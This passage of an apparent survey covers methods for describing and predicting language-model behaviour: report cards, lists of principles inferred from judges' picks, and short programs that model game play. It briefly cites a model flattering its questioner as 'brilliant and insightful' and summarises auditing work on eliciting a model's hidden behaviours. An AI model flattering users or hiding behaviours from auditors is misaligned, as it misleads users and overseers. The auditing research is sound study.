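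Yang and colleagues compared PRESS with a simpler method that gives the evaluator all the answers at once. PRESS did better in both matching and ranking on most of the four subjects. The simpler method's cards tended to be too general and to miss finer points.

Later rounds helped slightly. With Llama 3 70B as the guesser, cards from the first round averaged 64% correct matches and those from the fifth averaged 67%. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of the gain over chance came from the first eight answers.

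### Ratings by people

Eighteen volunteers gave 230 ratings of the cards. Each volunteer saw a question, a student's answer and an excerpt from the student's card, and rated the excerpt from one to five for relevance, informativeness and clarity. All three averages were above four.

These ratings are weak evidence of how useful a whole card is. A language model had already picked out the parts of the card that related to the question and answer, so nobody had to search through hundreds of words, and high relevance scores are unsurprising. The volunteers had also seen the student's answer. The two-phase simulatability test described earlier would have measured what the card added.

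When Yang and colleagues gave a language model the same instructions as the volunteers, its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.27 for relevance, 0.31 for informativeness and 0.04 for clarity). This is a reason for caution about the matching and ranking results, because the readers in both were language models, and a card that helps Llama 3.1 405B may not help a person as much.

### Predicting newer models

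The student models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tested other ways to predict what a model will do.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicts a model's actions from other actions, which makes it closer to the sample answers than to the report cards. In one test, the researchers held back all of a model's decisions and predicted them from its answers to questions about probabilities. In another, they did the reverse. They also predicted behaviour in a subject area or a style of question that they had left out when fitting their statistical model.

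Predictions were much less accurate for less capable language models. More capable models behaved more consistently across settings, so predicting them took less information about each setting. A description of this kind of behaviour might therefore be shorter for a stronger model at the same fidelity. The opposite may be true of mistakes, since GPT-4o's errors in school mathematics were harder to summarise than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The reader in the 2026 work was a statistical program, which can use a large table of past actions more easily than a person can.

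*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks models to describe themselves, and one of its prompts requests a description that would cause the behaviour if used as an instruction. This suggests testing a prose description by giving it to a model as an instruction and comparing the outputs with the original behaviour. But a model may reply with an example of the behaviour instead of a description. When asked to describe the sentiment of the flattering answer it was about to give, one model called the questioner "brilliant and insightful", which leaves the reader to infer the general rule.

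*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses both prose and examples to summarise many guesses about a model's unusual habits. A language model groups guesses that refer to the same habit, gives each group a short label and a count, and keeps one or two of the original guesses. A further step reduces the summaries to exactly five predictions, even if the model has six important habits. Like the threshold in PRESS, this limit forces merging, but the counts preserve some evidence of how often each guess came up, which is not the same as how often the model shows the habit.

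*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) grades more strictly. The researchers know the model's true behaviour and ask the model to predict it. A second language model extracts exactly one claim from each reply, choosing the most specific prediction or, if there are several, the one that would most influence an auditor. A judge then compares that claim with the true behaviour. This stops a model from scoring well just by listing many possibilities, which was a risk when PRISM took the best of five descriptions of a feature. But it also discards any other correct predictions, so the method is better suited to finding one hidden behaviour than to grading a report card with ten entries.

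## Lists of principles that reproduce a judge's preferences

Report cards summarise a model's skills in prose, and a reader has to work out from them what the model will answer. Predicting a judge is a narrower task, because the judge, a person or a language model, only picks the better of two answers to the same request. AI companies use large collections of these picks to train and rank language models. The picks come without reasons, and nobody can read tens of thousands of pairs of answers to work out what the judges like.

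In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) compress a judge's preferences into a few sentences. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the preferences and looks for a list that would reproduce them.

### From picks to principles

The method looks for the list c that maximises

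agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Here p stands for the judge's picks and p_M(c) for the picks a language model M makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the share of picks that match, so it measures fidelity. Like LIME's limit of K words, n caps the length without penalizing length below the cap. The formula also includes the reader, M, which most of the measures in earlier sections left out.

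Findeis and colleagues search for a good list in five steps.

1. Generate: a language model sees one pair of answers with the judge's pick marked, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain it. A second prompt asks for rules that favour a bad trait, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. Cluster: a program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. Sample: it keeps one rule from each group at random.
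4. Test: a language model applies each remaining rule to every pair, and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. Filter: the program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the picks or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

Testing and filtering the rules matter most. Choosing rules at random instead lowered agreement from 87% to 52% on one dataset and from 66% to 41% on another.

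### Agreement with and without a list

The table compares a model that picked the better answer without a list with the same model following one. Each list had five principles, or three for the individual users.

| Picks | Model | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
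| The same picks reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM (contentious topics), group A | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Only the AlpacaEval figures come from new comparisons. In the other rows, the researchers scored each list on the same picks they had used to write it. The two Chatbot Arena users had made only nine and twelve picks, so user A's gain is about one pick and user B's averages half a pick.

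The lists helped most when the judge's preferences differed from the model's. On ordinary AlpacaEval picks, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a list than without one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it focused on the five principles and neglected finer points it would otherwise have considered. On the reversed picks, the list more than doubled agreement, but a shorter description would have done better. Choosing the opposite of what GPT-4o picks without a list matches 72.3% of the reversed picks.

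Agreement on the invented tastes was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. There were only three tastes to find, so three perfect principles would have been enough, but the search doesn't always find all of them in its first three attempts.

### Better principles with little gain

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried to improve the principles themselves. Their version tests each candidate on a small sample and discards it if it seldom applies or is often wrong. A language model rewrites mediocre candidates after seeing examples of their successes and failures. They used six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with 30 principles per list.

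The new principles scored much better on the usual measures but reproduced only slightly more of the judge's picks. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, a principle applied to about 50% of the test comparisons, up from 17%, and was right in 62% of those, up from 60%. A language model following the whole list reproduced 65.5% of the picks, up from 64.5%, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points on each figure.

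The results differ when a program applies the list by counting. For each comparison, a language model decides which answer each principle favours, and the program then picks the answer that more principles favour.

| Picks | Language model, original principles | Language model, refined principles | Majority count, original principles | Majority count, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 68.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
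| Chatbot Arena | 60.5% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| PRISM | 68.2% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% |
| Average | 64.5% | 65.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |

The majority count gained four percentage points from the refined principles, and the language model gained one. Clifford and colleagues explain that a model reading a poor list can ignore useless principles, guess what vague ones mean and add its own criteria. The majority count can't do any of this, so it benefits more from a better list. Nearly all of the language model's gain came from AlpacaEval, which had the fewest test comparisons (128, against 400 for each of the others).

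Adding more principles didn't help much either. Under the majority count, agreement levelled off at 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it then fell, because weak principles began to outvote good ones. Agreement can fall here, unlike on a true length–fidelity curve, because the procedure had to keep adding principles.

### The same list with different readers

With the refined principles, the language model and the majority count were almost equally accurate, but they made the same pick in only 78.4% of comparisons, up from 73.4% with the original principles. A third method is to follow only the most accurate principle that applies. This agreed with the language model on 75.2% of comparisons after refinement, up from 71.0% before it.

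Models also disagree about single principles. Clifford and colleagues gave 60 of the original principles to all six models. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. Refined principles raised this only to 73.0%. One model applying the same principle twice reached the same verdict 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement is noise. The gap of about eight points suggests that the models also interpret the words differently.

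Findeis and colleagues found larger differences when they gave several models the same list for the reversed AlpacaEval picks. GPT-4o, which had written the list, reproduced 70.0% of the picks, while Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 59.7% and Claude 3 Opus 58.9%. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 39.5% with lists of the same kind, below the 50% expected by chance. It apparently could not favour bad answers consistently, even when instructed to. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

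The fidelity of a list of principles, like that of a structured pattern, therefore depends on who or what reads it. A rule about the number of characters in a request doesn't have this problem, because every competent reader applies it the same way. Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating the list together with whatever applies it. A regulator who receives a list "with 70% agreement" should at least ask which model produced that figure and what that model scored without the list.

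Comparing readers can also show how much of a score comes from the list itself. If a language model scores much higher than a simple count of the same principles, some of its accuracy probably comes from the model's own preferences.

### When a list pays for itself

If a judge picks the first answer half the time, each pick takes one bit to send without a description. Suppose that a reader with the list predicts 65% of the picks, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer the judge chose. The corrections then take

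H(0.35) ≈ 0.934 bits

per comparison, so the list saves about 0.066 bits each time. Five principles of 15 words, at 10 bits a word, cost 750 bits. The list pays for itself after 750 / 0.066, or about 11,400 comparisons. At the 15 bits a word used earlier for the chatbot's refusals, it would take about 17,000.

AlpacaEval has only 648 comparisons. A list that predicted 65% of them would save 43 bits in total, enough to pay for four words.

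The number of comparisons needed for a list to save more bits than it takes up depends on the model reading it. If the list for the reversed picks also took 750 bits, it would reach that point after about 6,300 comparisons with GPT-4o and 33,000 with Claude 3 Opus, relative to a coin-toss baseline. On ordinary AlpacaEval picks, GPT-4o's corrections take 0.85 bits per comparison without a list and 0.90 with one, so the list would never save bits.

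The calculation also assumes that the sender and receiver have the same model and get the same predictions from it, because the sender needs to know where the receiver will go wrong to send the right corrections. If the sender worked out the corrections with a language model but the receiver used a majority count, about 22% of the corrected picks would still be wrong, even with the refined principles.

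Counting bits can also change which principles look best. Findeis and colleagues measured how well single principles matched the judges on 7,490 PRISM picks.

| Principle | Relevant to | Right when relevant | Right minus wrong | Bits saved | Cost at 10 bits a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the overly long answer | 96.9% | 57.7% | About 1,120 | 125 | 100 |
| Prefer the numbered list | 17.7% | 71.6% | About 570 | 184 | 90 |

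Their filter would rank the first principle higher because it produces more right answers on balance. The second saves more bits because a few confident predictions can be worth more than many weak ones. (The costs use the original wording, which has ten words for the first principle and nine for the second.)

### Why a person may want the list anyway

A person can read a 75-word list of principles in about 20 seconds and may notice something that no agreement score would reveal, such as a preference for overly long answers. Few judges would state that preference as a principle, but training a model on their picks may make it long-winded.

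Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a more serious case. They described picks using 32 features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short label. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests. They reversed the picks in 1,000 such comparisons and trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on the result. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. In their comparison, Inverse Constitutional AI missed this pattern and tended to find more general principles. Of its top 50 principles, 28 helped predict the picks, compared with 43 of 50 features.

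A list can also expose a mistake in the data. Findeis and colleagues describe one of their invented preferences as green over blue. But their best list contained an instruction to choose answers about blue, and it matched 29 of the 30 choices, so the labels probably favoured blue.

People can read and correct a list of principles, but would find it hard to correct a reward model's weights. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) inferred people's preferences from their choices and described them in plain language, such as how much a person valued emotional depth in a film. Participants could then reject or change these statements. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the edits helped the model predict further choices.

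However, a list that matches the judge's picks may not give the judge's reasons. Clifford and colleagues compared lists that DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini derived from PRISM. One emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, and the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the picks, so agreement alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could choose among such lists to support a prejudice about a demographic group.

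### Noisy judges

Some picks can't be predicted from any list. If a judge follows a rule exactly but presses the wrong button in 20% of comparisons, even the correct rule has a fidelity of 80%. Datasets that combine many judges have a similar problem. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people in one dataset prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most prefer the opposite. A single principle about formatting will be wrong for one group unless the reader knows who is judging.

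They trained a reward model on the picks to estimate how predictable the picks were. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The reward model averaged 0.766 over seven datasets. The 32 features averaged 0.672, about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and using up to 128 features didn't raise the score. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score may therefore be noise in the picks, though a better model might find patterns that the reward model missed.

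### Principles that interact

A list may include both a preference for detailed answers and a preference for brief ones, without specifying which takes priority. The writer could add "go with the majority of the principles that apply", which adds 90 bits at 10 bits a word. This rule settles how to combine the principles, but not how to interpret each one. With the refined principles, it would lower average agreement by less than one percentage point compared with letting a language model decide.

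But a majority count gives every principle equal weight, and a judge may care about brevity only when the user asks for it. The refined principles add exceptions for such cases. One favours concrete details except when the request calls for brevity or a simplified format. In a pair of sample lists for AlpacaEval, the first ten principles average nine words before refinement and 17 after. If this is typical, refinement adds about 2,300 bits to a list of 30. At the average agreement rates above, a reader who uses a language model would need around 250,000 comparisons to offset the added length, and a reader who uses a majority count would need about 80,000.

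A decision tree could show the interactions explicitly, but like the trees for reviews, it is poorly suited to counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority count of d principles exactly, which is 16,384 leaves for 29 principles.

### Vague words

Vague words keep a list short but leave the reader to interpret them. A definition of "safe" that settled every case might take pages. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are fairly consistent in their own judgements of safety but don't share a definition of it. Models also differ on more specific criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked research reports against 931 written criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. Given how often each model said yes, they would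 have agreed on about 54% by chance.

Clearer wording can reduce such disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed ideas from how courts limit ambiguity in laws. They tested two interventions on 5,000 scenarios, and both made a panel of interpreters more consistent.

Readers can agree on how to apply a list of principles and still not reproduce the judge's preferences. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five language-model judges disagreed most. On a collection of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more often, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets Han and Kim had set in advance.

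The list may omit something that the human judges know. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that models came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. They did worse when its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits, such as marking an essay by the standard of other essays by language learners. The models' training may also explain part of this difference. Adding such conventions to a list would make it longer, and its author would first have to identify them.

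## Programs that predict how language models play a game

A program gives the same result on any computer that runs it, whereas two language models can read the same list of principles and predict different picks. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses short Python programs to describe how people and four language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each program follows a game round by round and gives the probability that the player will choose rock, paper or scissors next. The researchers searched for programs that predict well and are easy to read, using a formula to estimate how much work it takes to read the code.

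### The games

Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win was worth three points, a tie zero and a loss minus one. All the bots had patterns that a player could exploit, whereas the best strategy against a perfect opponent is to choose at random.

Seven bots each followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. For example, one cycled from rock to paper to scissors, and another copied the player's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next one, and played the move that would beat it.

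The human data came from an earlier study by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. They based their prompts on the instructions the people had received. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

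### How AlphaEvolve finds a program

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to edit programs repeatedly and keeps the edits that score well. For this task, a program receives both players' latest moves, the payoff and a memory that it updates after every round. It also has up to ten adjustable numerical parameters, such as one that sets how quickly the player learns.

1. The search starts from a template that gives all three moves the same probability.
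2. Gemini 2.5 Flash sees an existing program, a few others and their scores, and proposes changes to some lines.
3. An optimiser fits the new program's parameters to half of the games and tests its predictions on the other half, then swaps the halves.
4. AlphaEvolve scores the program on its predictions and on how easy the code should be to read. Programs with better scores are more likely to be the starting point for further edits.

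The search used only the odd-numbered games. The researchers then refitted the parameters and calculated the final scores on the even-numbered ones. They fitted one set of parameters to all the people together, because most had played only one game.

The score for predictions is the normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the moves the player made. If it gave two moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.32, the score is √(0.5 × 0.32) = 0.4. Guessing at random scores one third.

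The program that Wang and colleagues chose for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so each move takes −log₂ 0.491 = 1.03 bits to encode, compared with 1.58 for random guessing. A 300-round game takes 308 bits instead of 475. The program is between 3,500 and 4,000 characters long, or about 30,000 bits at eight bits per character, so it saves more bits than its own length after about 54,000 moves, or 180 games.

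### Estimating the work of reading code

Halstead effort is a formula from software engineering. It divides code into operators, such as "+" and "=", and operands, such as variable names and numbers. If a program has N₁ operators and N₂ operands in total, of which η₁ and η₂ are different, then

volume V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂),

difficulty D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂),

effort E = D × V.

The volume is a description length in bits, equal to the number of symbols in the program multiplied by the bits needed to pick each one from the program's own vocabulary. The difficulty rises when the code uses more kinds of operator or repeats the same operands more often.

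These three pieces of code show how a player might update the value of a move after seeing its payoff. The first replaces the old value with the payoff. The second adjusts the old value by a fraction of the prediction error, and the third does the same in two steps.

| Code | Volume | Difficulty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value = reward` | 4.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| `value = value + rate * error` | 18.1 | 2 | 36.2 |
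| `step = rate * error` and then `value = value + step` | 28.1 | 2.25 | 63.2 |

The second row has three operators, all distinct, and four operands, three of them distinct. Its volume is 7 × log₂ 6 = 18.1 and its difficulty is 3/2 × 4/3 = 2.

The last two rows show the same calculation, but the formula gives the two-step version a 75% higher effort score. Extra names did slow people down in the experiments on rule sets, but many programmers would find two short lines at least as easy as one longer line. The formula also ignores what the names mean, so replacing "reward" and "error" with random letters throughout a program would not change its Halstead effort.

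In a later extension of the method, Kasenberg and colleagues point out that the measure does not account for documentation, organisation or consistency. They had a second language model rewrite the finished programs to make them more readable, then checked that each new version gave the same outputs.

Halstead effort also estimates the work of understanding code, not of running it. A person could read one of the rock-paper-scissors programs in a few minutes, but working through 300 rounds by hand would take a very long time. In practice, a computer makes the predictions, and the person reads the code to find out what those predictions depend on.

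### The simplest program that is almost the best

AlphaEvolve produces many programs, most of which have lower fidelity and higher Halstead effort than some other program. The rest form the Pareto frontier, a curve along which fidelity rises only if Halstead effort rises too. It resembles a length–fidelity curve with Halstead effort in place of length.

Wang and colleagues found many programs with nearly the same likelihood but very different complexity. They therefore chose the program with the lowest effort among those on the frontier that scored within 0.005 of the best. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program scored 0.491, so the best one scored at most about 0.496.

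This allowance is small in bits. Going from 0.496 to 0.491 adds 0.015 bits per choice, or about 1,300 bits over 90,000 choices. A simpler program offsets this if it is about 160 characters shorter, which is two or three lines of code.

Under the minimum description length principle, the allowed drop in likelihood would depend on the amount of data. With a million choices, the same drop would add about 14,600 bits to the encoded data, so the simpler program would have to be shorter by that much, which is about half the length of the whole Flash program. A fixed tolerance of 0.005 keeps the program short however much behaviour it has to cover, which is more useful for understanding the main idea than for encoding the data.

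Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, measured how much effort such a trade can save. Their method, DataDIVER, first searches for the programs that predict best, ignoring complexity. It then simplifies them, rejecting any version whose likelihood falls below a set minimum. They applied it to five experiments in which people, rats, flies or monkeys learned which choices brought rewards. They tried three minimums between the likelihood of the best existing hand-made model and that of the best program found.

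| Share of the gain over the hand-made model that programs had to keep | Halstead effort compared with the best-fitting programs | The researchers' own experience of reading them |
|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | Easy to understand |

Programs that gave up a tenth of the gain had about 70% less Halstead effort. Those with half the gain were simpler on average than the hand-made models, with 59% of their Halstead effort. The last column gives some support to Halstead effort as a measure, since the researchers found the programs with lower scores easier to read. However, these researchers know the subject and designed the method. Nobody timed readers on the programs, although other researchers had done this with rule sets.

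### Counting parameters and counting code

The description must include the fitted parameters as well as the code, because the reader needs both to predict a player's moves. Halstead effort counts the parameters' names but not their values. If each value takes 32 bits, ten parameters add 320 bits, about 1% of the length of the Flash program.

Wang and colleagues write that all their programs have the same number of parameters. If so, counting parameters would not change the ranking. This is true of the published programs except the one for GPT 5.1, which uses nine of the ten available parameters, a difference too small to matter.

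In earlier work, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, to find programs that predict choices in data from three species. The programs in their paper, *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, predicted choices better than the best existing models, but the researchers searched mainly for accuracy, not simplicity.

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, did penalise complexity, by the number of parameters. A language model proposed three programs at a time for ten rounds, and saw the best program so far before each new attempt. The researchers ranked the programs by the Bayesian information criterion,

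BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood of all the choices together. Lower is better. In bits, each parameter costs ½ log₂ n, which is about 8 bits for 90,000 choices.

In one test, people chose between two options that each had four features. The best hand-made model needed four parameters to cover three common strategies, such as using only the most informative feature. The language model wrote a program that moves between the same strategies with one parameter and has a better average BIC (39.4 against 52.0).

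The BIC doesn't count code, so two programs with one parameter each get the same penalty even if one has 200 lines and the other has five. Wang and colleagues rejected it for the opposite reason. When every program has the same number of parameters, the BIC ranks them by likelihood alone.

### Comparison with a neural network and a hand-made model

To check that the programs predict well, Wang and colleagues compared the best-fitting ones with two other kinds of model. One was a recurrent neural network, which can learn almost any pattern in a sequence but is hard to interpret. The other extended a standard model from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games.

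The programs predicted all five kinds of player significantly better than the hand-made model. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the neural network did, and predicted the other three language models better than it did.

The hand-made model may have had too little data to learn from. It learns separately for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, and in a 300-round game each history occurs fewer than four times on average.

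Wang and colleagues attribute the neural network's weaker results to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training games. They tried only small networks, with 8 or 16 units per layer. Kasenberg and colleagues tried up to 128 units on their own datasets and found no significant difference on average between the networks and their best-fitting programs. The programs were better on three of the five datasets, but worse by 0.9 percentage points on the human dataset.

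The final scores are probably slightly too high. Wang and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the run that did best on the even-numbered games, so those games were not a completely independent test. They did this for all three methods, so it probably has little effect on the comparison.

### How much each player's program remembers about the opponent

All the chosen programs keep a table of how well each move has worked. They also keep a record of the opponent's moves, called the opponent model, and use it to predict the next one. The programs differ most in the size of this record.

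The simplest opponent model is a row of three numbers for how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. Against the bot that cycles through the three moves, the numbers are all about the same, so they don't help predict its next move. A 3×3 table records what the opponent tends to play after each of its own moves, so it would soon show that paper usually follows rock. A 3×3×3 table does this for every pair of previous moves.

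The published code also shows how many numbers each program carries from one round to the next.

| Player | Opponent model | Table of payoffs | All numbers carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 27 | 33 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | 57 |

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-rule bots. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models probably win more because they keep a more detailed model of the opponent.

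The results against particular bots complicate this explanation. People and GPT OSS 120B did little better than chance against two bots that the stronger models could exploit. Those bots choose their next move according to whether they won, lost or tied the last round, which depends on both players' moves. The larger opponent models record only the opponent's moves. The table of payoffs takes both players' moves into account, and the human program has a table of the same size as the stronger models'. (A player who wins almost every round does make such a bot predictable from its own moves, because the bot then keeps reacting to a loss.)

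The size of the opponent model may also partly reflect the data, as the size of the trees extracted from neural networks did. The human program describes the average of 411 people. Suppose a third of them used a 3×3 table, and including it raised the likelihood of their moves by 0.012. Averaged over all 411, the gain would be about 0.004, so the rule would choose a program without the table. Wang and colleagues expect expert human players to show more sophisticated opponent models.

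Even a single row of frequencies can represent quite different players, because one of the human program's parameters sets how fast the row changes. At a low value the row averages many rounds, and at the highest value it records only the opponent's last move. A reader needs the fitted value as well as the code to tell which of these players the program describes.

Halstead effort barely reflects the differences in the table. A programmer can enlarge an opponent model from 9 numbers to 27 by adding just one index to a few lines of code, but someone following the program by hand would have to track 18 more numbers.

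### Using one player's program to predict another

Wang and colleagues also tested each program on the other players' moves. They refitted the parameters each time, so the test compares the programs' structure, not their parameter values.

The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. The gap to the best program was zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. The GPT 5.1 gap is more than three times the tolerance the researchers used to choose programs, so GPT 5.1 seems to differ from the others in a way that affects prediction.

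The human program predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs were also significantly worse than the human program at predicting people. The program for GPT OSS 120B described all the other players poorly.

The zero gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro calls for caution about the size of its opponent model. If programs with 9 and 27 numbers predict Gemini's moves equally well, the data don't show which size is right, and the rule picks the program with less code. A more direct test would be to shrink only the opponent model in GPT 5.1's program and measure how much worse the predictions get.

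### Whether the players really work this way

Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses and do not claim that the programs show how the players actually decide. For the language models, a program can't be a literal account of the steps, though it could still produce the same choices. Each round was a separate query that included the full history of the game, so the language model kept nothing from the previous round and reread everything. The program carries a few dozen numbers forward from round to round and does not reread the history.

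The wording of the code can suggest more than the predictions support. The program for GPT OSS 120B includes a "regret" update and a comment about prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses. These terms may come from the model that wrote the code. The prompt in the appendix instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce "models of human behavior", even though four of the five players weren't human. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that searches of this kind inherit biases from the language model's training data. This weakens the case that the method avoids assumptions designed for people.

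Even experts can draw the wrong conclusion from readable code. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read their programs for human learning, they thought that people adjusted the value of a choice gradually after each reward, as in the second row of the table of code examples. They then had a computer delete or simplify each operation in turn and measure the effect. The gradual adjustment was unnecessary, and the program could replace the old value with the latest reward, as in the first row.

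This simpler rule led to a new prediction that the latest reward for a choice should encourage people to repeat it, but earlier rewards should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they went back to the data. A successful prediction is better evidence than a high likelihood here, because the search had not selected programs for matching this pattern. It still doesn't prove that people use the rule, since another program might make the same prediction.

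*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds evaluation steps that human researchers usually carry out themselves to the search for programs, so that programs are judged on more than how well they fit the data.

### Beyond one game

Rock-paper-scissors has three moves and nine possible outcomes per round, so a program can list everything that might matter about the last round. This isn't possible for most uses of a language model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that researchers often tailor cognitive models to one task, and that these models don't transfer easily to open-ended language.

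Even a small change to the game made prediction harder. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, the score of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.491 to 0.462. This drop is almost six times their tolerance of 0.005 and reduced the saving over random guessing by about a sixth, though they consider it relatively minor. The human program would probably do much worse, because it recognises wins and losses by their exact payoffs. With any other payoffs, it would treat every round as a tie unless someone rescaled the payoffs first.

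In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied programs to a much more varied task, ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. To model wrong answers, the researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle and a solver's wrong answer, and the model suggested changes to a few lines of the program. They kept the changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

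Programs reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong answers from people and about half of those from large reasoning models. The programs for people's errors were shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on the puzzles with handwritten solutions. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when it was used to reproduce correct answers. People therefore seem to make many of their mistakes by using a simpler rule than the puzzle requires.

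The method found a median of two different programs for each human error it could reproduce. All the programs for an error match the person's answer perfectly, so their fidelity can't be used to tell which rule the person followed, if any. Together the programs cover hundreds of puzzles, but each one describes an answer the researchers already had. A new puzzle needs a new program, and none of the existing ones predicts what a person or a model will answer.
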